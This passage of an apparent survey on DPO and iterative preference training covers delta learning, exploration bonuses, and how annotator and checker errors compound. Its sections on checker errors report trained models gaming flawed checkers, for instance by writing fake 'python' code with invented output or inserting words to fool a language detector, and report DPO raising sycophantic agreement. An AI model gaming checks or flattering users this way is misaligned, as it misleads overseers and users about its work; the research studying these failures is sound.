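Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the chosen responses needn't be good, because DPO can learn from the difference between two weak responses. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of responses from models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, always labelling the larger model's response as preferred instead of using an annotator. The trained model matched Tülu 3, a leading open model from the same starting point, across 11 benchmarks. Tülu 3's developers had used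 much larger models to write the responses and GPT-4o to judge them. The simpler method used about 6% as much computation to generate data and saved roughly $10,000 in judging fees.

The gain came from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses. In a separate test, supervised training on weak chosen responses lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. Geng and colleagues found that the chosen response must not be much worse than what the model already writes, but once that condition is met, the size of the difference matters more than the quality of the chosen response. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* found the reverse on AlpacaEval 2, where better chosen responses added 7 to 9 points and a wider gap added 3 to 5. This may be because imitating polished answers raises a chat benchmark score more than it raises an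 average over many skills.

One of their demonstrations also shows the danger of learning a direction from two points. They took a model that normally wrote about 6 bold section headings per answer and trained it to prefer answers with 3 headings to answers with 2. It then wrote 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. More headings counted as better in the experiment, so this was a success. But anyone who wanted well-organised answers would see the same failure as in the earlier three-response example, where the response was very long. One round of regeneration would have exposed it.

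### Pairs that reveal their authors

Delta learning has not always worked as well. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) kept the prompts of an existing dataset but replaced all the responses with those of one larger and one smaller model. Training on the original data, which was written by many models and ranked by an AI judge, raised OLMo2-1B-SFT's average score by 4.80 points. Training on the regenerated datasets, each using a single pair of models, lowered it by 0.14 points on average.

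They attribute this to habits of style. Suppose the larger model uses some feature, such as bullet points, with probability $p_c$, and the smaller one with probability $p_r$. Someone who looks only at this feature, and guesses when it doesn't distinguish the responses, will identify the chosen response with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bullet points 80% of the time and the smaller one 30%, bullet points alone predict 75% of the labels. More data doesn't help, because it has the same correlation. Using more models to write the responses partly solved the problem for most of the models tested, even without a judge.

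Ordinary iterative DPO avoids this problem because the same policy writes both responses. Before anyone judges the pair, both are equally likely to have a given style, so only the annotator's choices can link a style to the label. The APPS experiment lacked this protection whenever it paired a dataset solution with one of the model's own failed solutions.

When DPO improves a model using offline pairs, the gain may have little to do with whether the labels identify correct answers. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of maths responses from a smaller model, using all four combinations of right and wrong answers. The best and worst combinations differed by only 1.1 points, and pairs with two wrong answers still helped.

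### Fixed pairs in recent open models

Recent open models combine offline DPO with online training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes DPO as a way to gain abilities beyond those supervised training can provide. Its delta learning pairs contrast responses from a stronger model with those from a much weaker one, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers follows. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the DPO stage used 125,000 delta learning pairs, another 125,000 pairs based on GPT-4.1's judgements of output from 23 models, and 10,000 conversations with several turns. The same paper found that the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement, or going along with the user, more than doubled after DPO. The later online stage did not remove this behaviour, perhaps because tasks with checkable answers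 seldom test for it.

*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained with DPO on Olmo's fixed pairs. At first, DPO made it less accurate than the supervised model, although the same recipe had caused no such drop in a conventional model. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, and its training included a mechanism to spread tokens evenly among them. Once the developers switched that mechanism off, DPO improved response quality. The fixed pairs had not caused the problem, which is a reason to be cautious about blaming the data when a single DPO run fails.

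The table compares the main results. The rows on regenerated data show the change from offline DPO, and the rows on fixed pairs show the change from the model before DPO.

| Study | Source of responses | Annotator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, safety | Latest model, four rounds | Learned reward model | Safety 71.8% → 99.9%, helpfulness −1.62 → −2.96 |
| Xu and colleagues, CodeContests | Regenerated programs | Test cases | 0% → 3.2% (15.2% before DPO) |
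| Lanchantin and colleagues, NuminaMath | Current model | Answer checker | 36.4% → 39.6% |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2 | Current model | Reward model | 39.4% → 62.8% |
| *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* | Latest model, three rounds | Preference model trained on the old pairs | 63.3% → 72.7% (68.0% with DP3O) |
| *OffSeeker* | Fixed: one batch from the starting model | AI judge | +1.0 to +3.9 points |
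| *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, AlpacaEval 2 | Fixed: other models | Reward model | 12.7% → 36.5% |
| Curci and colleagues | Fixed: many models | AI judge | +4.80 points |
| Curci and colleagues | Fixed: two models | Model size | −0.14 points |

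## Failures that regeneration does not reach

Iterative DPO can correct a mistake only if the policy generates a response that reveals it. Suppose a developer samples eight responses to a prompt in each of three rounds, or 24 in all. If the policy generates some excellent response 1% of the time, that response has a 21% chance of appearing at least once. If the policy generates it one time in a million, the chance is 0.0024%. Pairing the best of the eight with the worst doesn't help, because the excellent response may not be among them. Regeneration is therefore passive exploration, and later rounds reach the missing response only if training on other responses happens to make it more likely.

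### A better response that never appears

Xie and colleagues prove that online DPO can need a number of pairs exponential in $1/\beta$. Their example has one prompt and two responses, $a$ with reward 1 and $b$ with reward 0.5. The reference policy gives $a$ with probability $\varepsilon = e^{-1/(8\beta)}$, and training can choose only between the reference and the optimal policy.

1. Online DPO starts from the reference and samples two responses. Both are $b$ with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^2$.
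2. Two identical responses always have a margin of zero, so the loss is $\log 2$ under either policy and the label carries no information.
3. DPO has no reason to leave the reference, so the next pair comes from the same policy.
4. After $1/(2\varepsilon)$ pairs, the chance that $a$ has never appeared is still about 37%.

At $\beta = 0.01$, the reference policy scores 0.5 on the RLHF objective. A policy that always gives $a$ would score 0.875, which is its reward of 1 minus a KL penalty of 0.125. The same argument applies to iterative and offline DPO.

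| $\beta$ | How often the reference gives $a$ | Pairs after which $a$ is still missing about 37% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 in 12 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 1 in 518 | 259 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 268,000 | 134,000 |
| 0.005 | 1 in 72 billion | 36 billion |

The good response gets rarer in the table as $\beta$ falls because the proof uses a different reference policy for each $\beta$, not because lowering $\beta$ makes a given model write good responses less often. When $\beta$ is large, the KL penalty for moving to a very rare response would exceed the gain in reward, so the optimal policy would not favour that response. A smaller $\beta$ reduces this penalty, so the optimal policy can consist of responses that the reference almost never gives.

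At $\beta = 0.05$, a common setting, this example delays DPO by only a few pairs. Larger differences in reward make the problem worse. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) gives a more general form of the bound, which is the smaller of $e^{R/\beta}$ and the highest ratio of any response's probability under the optimal policy to its probability under the reference policy. With rewards between 0 and $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponential is about 22,000, though the bound leaves out constants.

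The proof also allows DPO to keep the reference policy whenever the two policies tie. A learner that tried the other policy once would find $a$ almost immediately.

### Choosing the more hopeful policy

Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), which Xie and colleagues propose as the remedy, breaks such ties in favour of the untried policy. It adds one term to the online DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{XPO}} = \sum_i -\log\sigma(m_i) \;+\; \alpha \sum_i \log \pi_\theta(\tilde y_i \mid x_i)$$

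$m_i$ is the usual margin for pair $i$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the new term. One response in each pair comes from the current policy and the other, $\tilde y_i$, from the reference. Minimising the loss now also lowers the probability of the reference's typical responses. In the two-response example, $\log \pi(b)$ at $\beta = 0.01$ is almost zero for the reference and about −37 for the optimal policy. XPO therefore switches from the reference to the optimal policy after the first uninformative pair, and the next pair compares $a$ with $b$.

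To see why this counts as optimism, rearrange the formula that links rewards to policies:

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \hat r(x,\tilde y) = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tilde y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde y \mid x)}$$

In this equation $\hat r$ includes the constant for each prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the highest RLHF score that any policy could reach if $\hat r$ were the true reward. Making $\tilde y$ less probable therefore implies a reward $\hat r$ under which much better responses than $\tilde y$ exist. Among policies that fit the recorded preferences about equally well, XPO leans towards the one whose implied reward is most optimistic. If that optimism is correct, the policy earns a high reward; otherwise, it generates the overrated response, the annotator rejects it, and the DPO term corrects the error.

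XPO thus causes, by design, the kind of drift that makes offline DPO fail. Policies A and B from the earlier three-response example have the same DPO loss, but the log probability averaged over the reference's responses is −2.4 under A and −4.5 under B. B therefore scores better on XPO's objective, even though it gives the unjudged $y_3$ 90% of the time. Offline, $y_3$ would stay unjudged, but in XPO 88% of the next pairs would compare it with $y_1$ or $y_2$.

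Xie and colleagues prove that after $T$ pairs the shortfall on the RLHF objective is at most of the order of

$$(V+R)\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}(\Pi)\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{T}}$$

apart from logarithms of $T$. The bound holds with probability $1-\delta$ for a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies whose implicit rewards lie between $-V$ and $V$. The coverability constant $C_{\mathrm{cov}}(\Pi)$ is the largest ratio of any candidate's probabilities to those of the best possible data distribution, whereas ordinary coverage uses the reference. In the two-response example, an even mix of $a$ and $b$ keeps this constant at or below 2. The optimal policy's ratio to the reference at $\beta = 0.01$ is 268,000.

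### Fewer judgements, but not fewer samples

The guarantee assumes that each update finds the exact minimum of the XPO loss. The extra term makes the loss non-convex, even for simple policies built on fixed features, and Xie and colleagues expect the minimum to become harder to find as $\beta$ shrinks.

Foster and colleagues show that this difficulty extends beyond one loss function. They count the judgements an algorithm needs separately from the responses it must generate. Poor coverage by the starting model need not increase the number of judgements. But in the worst case, every algorithm in their framework must generate at least the number of responses given by the general bound above, whether or not it explores deliberately. If a good response has a probability of one in a million, exploration can spare the annotator a million judgements, but the algorithm must still generate about a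 million responses.

They also prove that no method can both use few judgements and run in polynomial time if it explores only through a sequence of trained policies, as XPO does. Their alternative, SpannerSampling, uses extra computation while generating responses and narrows the search with the starting model. The number of judgements it needs doesn't depend on coverage, and its running time grows only polynomially with the coverage constant. These results concern policies with fixed features, so they show what is possible in principle rather than how to train a full language model.

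### When plain iterative DPO is enough

Kim, Yun and colleagues found that plain on-policy DPO converges within a few rounds. This is compatible with the exponential delay because fast convergence begins only if the first batch is large enough to overcome poor initial coverage. In the two-response example at $\beta = 0.01$, a batch of 10,000 pairs has a 7% chance of containing $a$. A batch of ten million would contain it in about 75 pairs, which is usually enough to make it common in the next round.

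Kim, Yun and colleagues offer much the same reconciliation, noting that the exponential bound doesn't describe how the error falls once the data exceed the threshold. They also say the bound applies to any learner, online or offline. That is right for the number of generated responses, but too broad for the number of judgements, which XPO reduces.

The two-response example also rules out learning through shared features, which did occur in Song and colleagues' three-response example. Language models usually have more information to learn from. For an ordinary chat request, many of the policy's samples are passable and differ in useful ways, so passive exploration should work well. It is more likely to stall on a hard proof or program for which every sample fails.

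### Starting exploration from old pairs

Deliberate exploration can build on existing data. In *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024) train with XPO's loss on new pairs together with pairs from an existing dataset. In their method, HPO (distinct from Song and colleagues' HyPO), the old pairs reduce the number of directions left to explore, even if they contain none of the best policy's responses.

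For rewards that depend linearly on $d$ features, Bose and colleagues bound the shortfall after $T$ new pairs by a term proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\, d_{\mathrm{hyb}}}{T}}$$

where $d_{\mathrm{hyb}}$ is the number of directions that the old pairs cover poorly. Without old pairs, no method can do better than the order of $d/\sqrt{T}$ in the worst case. With 100 features and 25 poorly covered directions, the hybrid bound is half as large, so the same accuracy takes a quarter as many new judgements. This ignores logarithms and a factor of $e^{2R}$. HPO beat purely online and purely offline methods on an artificial problem with 500 possible responses, but Bose and colleagues didn't test it on a language model.

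*Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024) uses random sampling for exploration instead of adding a bonus. The algorithm starts with a probability distribution over possible reward functions, based on old preferences. At each step it draws one function at random, gives the response that function rates highest, and updates the distribution with the score it receives. Where the old data are uninformative, the functions differ, so the algorithm tries different responses. It also estimates how careful and knowledgeable the original annotators were, and explores more when their labels are unreliable. The theory covers a fixed list of responses with linear rewards, and the online phase needs numerical scores rather than comparisons.

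### Gains in language models

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) finds a flaw in how some earlier papers derived their exploration bonuses. Those papers add a bonus for the highest RLHF score attainable under the learned reward. With the usual KL penalty, that score is $\beta \log Z(x)$, the constant that cancels out of the DPO loss, so the bonus has no effect on the policy. XPO's actual loss avoids this problem because its bonus term depends on how far that constant exceeds the reward of a typical response.

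Li and colleagues propose a family of bonuses (GEB) that push the model harder towards responses the reference model rarely gives. In practice, they apply the bonus only to rejected responses, to avoid making preferred ones less likely. This also strengthens the ordinary push against rejected responses, so the gains may not come entirely from exploration.

A response that was rare under the reference may no longer be uncertain after several rounds of judging. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore base their bonus on the comparisons already made. Their method, DEPO, represents a pair by the difference $\psi$ between the model's internal representations of the two responses. The uncertainty of the pair is proportional to

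$$\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1} \psi}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_s \psi_s \psi_s^\top$$

where the sum runs over earlier pairs and $\lambda$ is a small constant. With $\lambda = 1$ and vectors of length one, a direction that no earlier pair has tested has an uncertainty of 1, and one that 99 pairs have tested has an uncertainty of 0.1.

All experiments in the table train models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for three rounds. The GEB column shows the best of three variants, which slightly overstates the method's performance.

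| Experiment and test | DPO | XPO | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2 | 27.3% | 29.4% | – |
| Xie and colleagues, Arena-Hard | 24.9 | 27.2 | – |
| Li and colleagues, held-out prompts, Mistral | 78.4% | 79.7% | 81.0% (GEB) |
| Li and colleagues, held-out prompts, Llama | 73.1% | 72.4% | 75.0% (GEB) |
| Zhang and colleagues, held-out prompts | 72.5% | 72.9% | 74.1% (DEPO) |
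| Zhang and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2 | 36.1% | 38.2% | 41.6% (DEPO) |
| Zhang and colleagues, medium programming problems | 14.5% | 15.2% | 18.8% (DEPO) |

XPO beats DPO by at most 2.3 points and does worse in one case. Xie and colleagues warn that a different random seed can change win rates by 3 to 4 points. Their implementation departed from the theory by drawing both responses from the current policy and switching the bonus off in the third round. In the 2025 conference version, they describe their focus as purely theoretical.

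Some departures from the theory may help. DEPO's average reward after three rounds was 0.21 when Zhang and colleagues drew both responses from the current policy, compared with −2.63 when they drew one from the previous policy and the other from the original reference. Many of the pairs with a reference response were probably too easy for the model to learn much from.

There is modest evidence that the bonuses widen the search. The ten most common directions of difference between responses accounted for 69% of the variation in DPO's pairs and 59% in DEPO's. In Li and colleagues' experiment, however, standard measures of wording variety barely changed.

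The theory predicts that exploration should help most where good responses are rare, and Li and colleagues tested this on maths. They removed every problem that Qwen2.5-7B solved within two attempts, which left about 12,000. They trained the model on these, then gave it 16 attempts at each problem in three benchmarks. With DPO it solved an average of 56.9% at least once, and with the GEB variants 61.9% to 62.8%. This is the best support here for deliberate exploration, but correct solutions to the training problems were not necessarily very rare, because a model that succeeds 20% of the time fails twice in a row 64% of the time. Each training pair also needed a correct response, so the experiment doesn't show that GEB can solve problems for which the model never produces a correct answer.

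### Unfamiliar prompts

Even perfect exploration of responses would test the policy only on the prompts in the training set. Suppose a developer collects 60,000 prompts from real use, where one kind of request makes up one in a million prompts. The training set has about a 6% chance of including even one such request.

Some improvement does carry over to new prompts. Zhang and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback prompts and measured the win rate of each round's model against the starting model. Between the first and third rounds of DPO, the win rate rose from 62.4% to 72.5% on held-out prompts of the same kind and from 78.1% to 91.2% on AlpacaEval prompts. However, the same preference model labelled the training pairs and judged both tests, and AlpacaEval's prompts, like UltraFeedback's, are general instructions.

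Academic benchmarks are further from the training prompts. The table compares iterative DPO in two experiments that started from closely related Llama-3-8B models.

| Benchmark | Experiment | Before training | Round 1 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | Zhang and colleagues | 71.8% | 76.7% | 77.4% |
| GSM8K | Xie and colleagues | 73.5% | 77.8% | 72.9% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Zhang and colleagues | 53.5% | 56.2% | 59.6% |
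| TruthfulQA | Xie and colleagues | 53.4% | 59.7% | 61.8% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | Zhang and colleagues | 32.4% | 32.8% | 31.2% |
| GPQA | Xie and colleagues | 30.4% | 30.0% | 28.7% |

TruthfulQA scores improved with more rounds in both experiments. On school maths, the later rounds erased the first round's gain in one experiment and slightly extended it in the other. Scores on graduate-level science drifted down in both, but that benchmark has only a few hundred questions, so the decline could be due to chance. XPO ended 3 points above DPO on school maths in Xie and colleagues' experiment and 1 point above it in Zhang and colleagues'. A bonus for unusual responses may therefore limit some side effects, but it provides no direct way to detect them on prompts left out of the training data.

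None of these three groups tested harmful requests, but Razin and colleagues found that refusals dropped on held-out requests, so harm can generalise too. Fresh responses don't always prevent this, since maths accuracy fell after online training on chat prompts.

To cover more situations, a developer has to change the prompts as well. Xie and colleagues used a different set of 20,000 in each round, but a new set from the same source tends to miss the same rare requests. Zhang and colleagues mention an online method that chooses which prompts to send for judgement. This can save effort, but it can't select a kind of request that the pool lacks. A language model could enlarge the pool by writing new prompts. Without guidance, though, it would mostly write prompts of familiar kinds, so the problem of passive exploration would recur in the prompts instead of the responses. An uncertainty measure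 like DEPO's might help here too, by favouring prompts whose responses differ in ways that earlier pairs haven't tested.

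## How annotator errors enter the regeneration loop

Each round of regeneration produces new responses that an annotator must judge, whichever prompts the developer chooses. Old labels can't replace these judgements, because each label records only how two particular responses compared. Every round therefore gives the annotator new chances to make mistakes, which do more lasting harm if they follow a pattern that training can reinforce.

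### Random errors and repeated ones

Suppose a policy answers a prompt with a long response 10% of the time and a short one otherwise, and the long response has a true reward 0.5 units lower. The developer runs iterative DPO at $\beta = 0.5$, collects plenty of labels and uses the latest policy as the next reference. The table shows how often the policy gives the long response under three annotators. The first follows the Bradley-Terry model with the true rewards, the second does the same but has 20% of its labels flipped at random, and the third adds one unit to the long response's reward.

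| Annotator | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 10% | 3.9% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 20% random flips | 10% | 5.8% | 3.3% | 1.8% |
| Biased towards length | 10% | 23% | 45% | 69% |

Random flips slow the improvement, but the bias reverses it. The bias also affects more of the data each round, because the share of pairs that compare a long response with a short one rises from 18% to about half after two rounds. If the developer kept the original reference, the long response would stay at 23%, and the bias would still do harm, but the harm wouldn't grow each round.

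*Checking the Checkers* (2026) draws the same distinction for automatic checkers. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct. It is systematic if some other feature of the answer, such as its layout or a certain word, makes it more likely. Training can then teach the policy to show or avoid that feature. Random errors only shrink the training signal, multiplying it by $1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$, where $\rho^+$ is the share of wrong responses that the checker accepts and $\rho^-$ is the share of correct ones that it rejects. With rates of 10% and 20%, 70% of the signal remains.

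In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced errors of both kinds into a checker for sums of decimal numbers, a task where they always knew the right answer. They trained two models with a variant of GRPO.

| Planted error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Moderate random errors | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final level |
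| Accepts answers close to the right number | Levels off too low |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Levels off too low |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls to almost zero |

Wrongly rejecting good answers did little lasting damage because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered the rejection. Even when the checker rejected every answer in English, one model recovered by switching to Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive English words that fooled the language detector.

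The two keywords had different effects because the model answered differently to include each one. It opened with "Certainly" and then mostly reasoned correctly, but it included "python" by writing imitation code and inventing the output, so training rewarded a way of answering that usually gave the wrong number.

The checker's initial error rate did not predict how much it would harm final accuracy. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer had a lower initial error rate than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse final accuracy. A developer who measures a checker's accuracy only once, before training, could therefore choose the more harmful one.

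These results apply to iterative DPO only by analogy, but the analogy is fairly close. If every response passes, there are no pairs of passing and failing responses to train on, and learning stops. If the trigger tends to appear with wrong answers, many pairs will have a wrong answer as the chosen response.

### What a rare passing answer is worth

Sampling more responses per prompt can also select for a checker's mistakes. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, studied this in iterative DPO on maths problems, where a common recipe samples up to 16 answers and pairs one that passes with one that fails. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability $p$, and the checker accepts a wrong answer with probability $f$. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, the chance that a passing answer is wrong is

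$$\frac{(1-p)f}{p + (1-p)f}$$

If the annotator accepts 5% of wrong answers ($f = 5\%$), the share of accepted answers that are wrong is about 5% for a problem that the model solves half the time, 49% for one that it solves 5% of the time, and 83% for one that it solves 1% of the time. Sampling more answers doesn't change this share for a given problem. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites a related result for code, that false positives limit what resampling until an answer passes can achieve, however much compute is used.

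Sampling more answers per problem changes which problems enter the training data. A hard problem usually drops out when only two answers are sampled, because both fail, but with 16 answers one may pass and the problem stays in. Rao and colleagues prove that the expected chance that the first passing answer is wrong grows with $N$, the number of the attempt on which it appears. The proof assumes the same $f$ for every problem, although a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question is more likely to match by luck.

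To check the prediction, they generated up to eight answers per problem with Qwen3-8B and grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both a passing and a failing answer. Three mathematicians with PhDs then reviewed 100 passing answers from each group, without knowing which group an answer came from.

| Attempts needed | False positives, human review | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
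|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

With 100 answers per group, the rise from 28% to 49% is about three times its standard error, but the rise from 28% to 35% could be due to chance. Only one person reviewed each answer, so the experiment doesn't show how often experts would disagree.

Many of these false positives may have the right final answer. The checker compares only final answers, while the instructions for the AI judges also required sound reasoning. In one example from Llama, the correct answer was $\sqrt{2}+1$, about 2.414. The model calculated 2.42, produced strings of unrelated words, and then gave 2.414. Training on such a response rewards the unrelated words as well as the correct answer.

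### The distance to a rare answer

Rao and colleagues also argue that learning from rare answers is costly even with a perfect checker. Suppose the reference solves a problem with probability $1/N$ and the new policy must solve it with probability $q$. Sorting all answers into right and wrong can't increase the KL divergence between the two policies, so the divergence must be at least that between the two success rates. For large $N$ this is approximately

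$$q \log N - H(q), \qquad H(q) = -q\log q - (1-q)\log(1-q)$$

At $q = 0.9$, these leading terms give about 0.3 nats for $N = 2$ and 2.2 nats for $N = 16$, where a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. The policy must therefore move much further to learn to solve reliably a problem it almost never solves.

But the bound depends on how hard the problem is for the reference model, not on how the developer found the chosen answer. Any method that raises the success rate from one in 16 to 90% is subject to the same lower bound, including the alternative that Rao and colleagues propose. Developers can avoid it by leaving out hard problems, but they then lose the improvement too.

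The trained policy's divergence from the reference grew from 0.0031 with two samples to 0.0071 with 16. However, the larger samples also produced about three times as many training pairs, which could by itself explain much of the increase.

### Correcting failed answers

Their alternative is proximal alignment via corrective exploration (PACE), which samples only two answers to each problem. If one is right and one wrong, they form an ordinary pair. If both are right, PACE drops the problem. If both are wrong, it takes three further steps:

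1. The model receives the problem, one of its failed attempts and the correct final answer, and writes a new derivation.
2. A filter removes the final answer from this derivation and tests whether the model still reaches it from the reasoning alone.
3. If it does, the derivation becomes the chosen response, and whichever failed attempt the policy considers more probable becomes the rejected one.

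PACE gives the model information that ordinary sampling lacks, and can produce preference pairs for problems where 16 samples might contain no correct answer. However, it needs an answer key, and its filter relies on the same model that wrote the derivation.

The table shows average scores on five maths benchmarks after four rounds.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
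| Before training | 17.9 | 55.2 | 54.6 |
| 2 samples | 21.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| 4 samples | 21.1 | 57.5 | 56.5 |
| 8 samples | 20.6 | 57.3 | 56.9 |
| 16 samples | 20.7 | 57.8 | 56.9 |
| PACE | 22.2 | 57.5 | 57.6 |

On Llama, PACE scored 22.2, compared with 20.7 for 16 samples, and processed each problem in a fifth of the time. But plain DPO with two samples reached 21.7, and both it and PACE had a standard deviation of 0.5 across three runs. Most of the advantage over 16 samples therefore came from sampling less rather than from correcting failures. On Qwen3-4B, 16 samples did slightly better than PACE.

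The models may differ because a larger sample adds different kinds of pairs for each. Llama fails most of these problems, so a larger sample mainly adds hard problems with a rare passing answer. Qwen solves many of them, so a larger sample also adds easy problems with a rare failure, and the chosen answers to those are usually sound.

Another test casts doubt on false positives as the main cause of Llama's decline. When every method used 5,000 training pairs, the score was 21.3 with two samples and 21.4 with 16, although the paper's text describes a decline at 16. If the pairs from larger samples were much worse, they should have lowered the score in this test too. The number of pairs, or the amount of training on them, may matter more.

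### When the answer key is wrong

Rao and colleagues then replaced 20% of the reference answers with 0. This is a systematic error, since a policy can learn to answer "0". The last column shows how often the search found an answer that matched a false reference answer of 0.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Matches to a false 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 samples | 20.0% | 19.1% | 16.8% | 12.7% | 4.3% |
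| 16 samples | 19.5% | 20.3% | 20.8% | 19.1% | 28.1% |
| PACE | 18.3% | 19.1% | 20.1% | 20.4% | 4.9% |

As the theory predicts, sampling 16 answers produced far more false matches than sampling two. Yet sampling two answers, which produced the fewest false matches, gave by far the worst results. Rao and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of useful pairs, but corrupting the answer key reduced the number of pairs by only 12%, and sampling two answers had worked well with a correct key. The poor results remain largely unexplained, but they show that a small candidate pool isn't enough by itself to protect training from errors in the key.

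PACE improved in every round, probably in part because its filter rejected derivations that didn't lead naturally to 0. On a task where reasoning is harder to check, the same step could teach a model to justify wrong answers more convincingly.

### Fresh labels for a learned reward model

When the annotator is a reward model, some of its errors arise because it was trained on too few relevant comparisons, and new labels can correct these. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measured the effect over four rounds of PPO. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, which stood in for people, labelled new responses to 1,000 prompts. A much smaller reward model learned from these labels, and a 410-million-parameter policy then trained against the smaller model.

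In the first round, the gold score became negative once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. In later rounds, which used new labels, the score stayed positive even at high divergence. The gap between the two reward models shrank, but gains levelled off after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four.

Training the small reward model on the pooled labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the policy from the supervised model each round also worked better than continuing from the previous round's policy. Continued policies became less varied, and after they overoptimised again in the second round, their average gold score never rose above zero. For iterative DPO, the closest equivalent would be to train a fresh copy of the starting model on all the pairs so far.

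The gold model both labelled the responses and scored whether the policy had improved, so the experiment measures how well fresh labels correct the small model's mistakes. A bias shared by the annotators would persist through every round undetected.

### Improving the demonstrations instead

Annotators who are unreliable because the task is too hard for them probably wrote poor demonstrations as well. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) simulated this by having small models supervise larger ones. In one setting, a 2-billion-parameter model wrote solutions to school maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on them, and a classifier based on the small model then judged the larger model's answers.

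The larger model was more accurate than its teacher, but it also copied some of the teacher's mistakes. Correcting these requires a big change to the policy, and hence a small $\beta$. Smaller values of $\beta$ did work better when the comparisons were perfect. When the comparisons were unreliable, a small $\beta$ led to overoptimisation, and only a large $\beta$ gave any improvement, but it also preserved the mistakes copied from the teacher.

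Iterative label refinement (ILR) uses the comparisons to improve the demonstrations. Each round splits the demonstrations into two halves and trains a model on each. Each model then answers the prompts from the half it wasn't trained on, which makes it less likely to repeat memorised mistakes. The annotator compares each new answer with the existing demonstration, and preferred answers replace up to 15% of the demonstrations. Training then restarts from the pretrained weights on the updated set.

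The table shows accuracy on the maths problems. It includes two of the losses designed for random label noise.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| cDPO | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| rDPO | 35.7% | 34.9% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| ILR | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

DPO got worse even though it received new responses and new judgements in every round. Softening the labels with cDPO helped a little. rDPO, which corrects for random flips, didn't help, as one would expect when the errors have a pattern.

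Ye and colleagues say that the demonstrations improve as long as the annotator picks the better answer more than half the time. This holds if the new answers are at least as accurate as the demonstrations they might replace. If half the demonstrations are right but only 40% of the new answers are, and their errors are independent, the annotator must choose correctly more than 60% of the time when exactly one of the two is right for the demonstrations to improve. ILR should therefore level off as the demonstrations improve, which may be why accuracy slipped in the fourth round. Replacing demonstrations without comparisons made the models worse on every task.

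A smaller study with people gave similar results. Workers had one or two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations, and up to a minute for each comparison. Over two rounds, ILR improved more than DPO. But the results most resembled the simulation with poor demonstrations and reliable comparisons, so the study is better evidence that ILR fixes bad demonstrations than that it copes with bad judgements. ILR has less to correct when the starting model is already good.

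### Where repeated rounds lead

Regeneration can also go wrong when every label faithfully records the annotator's preferences. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* studies this for IPO, whose optimal policy after each round has a simple form:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{\alpha}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1-\alpha}\, e^{w_t(y)/\beta}$$

As before, $\alpha$ is the degree to which the reference follows the latest policy. The new term $w_t(y)$ is the probability that response $y$ beats a response sampled in round $t$. A share $\lambda$ of the samples comes from the latest policy and the rest from a fixed source.

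Suppose three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability $\tfrac12 + a$. Giving each response a third of the probability would be a stable compromise, but the paper proves that the policy oscillates around it without settling if

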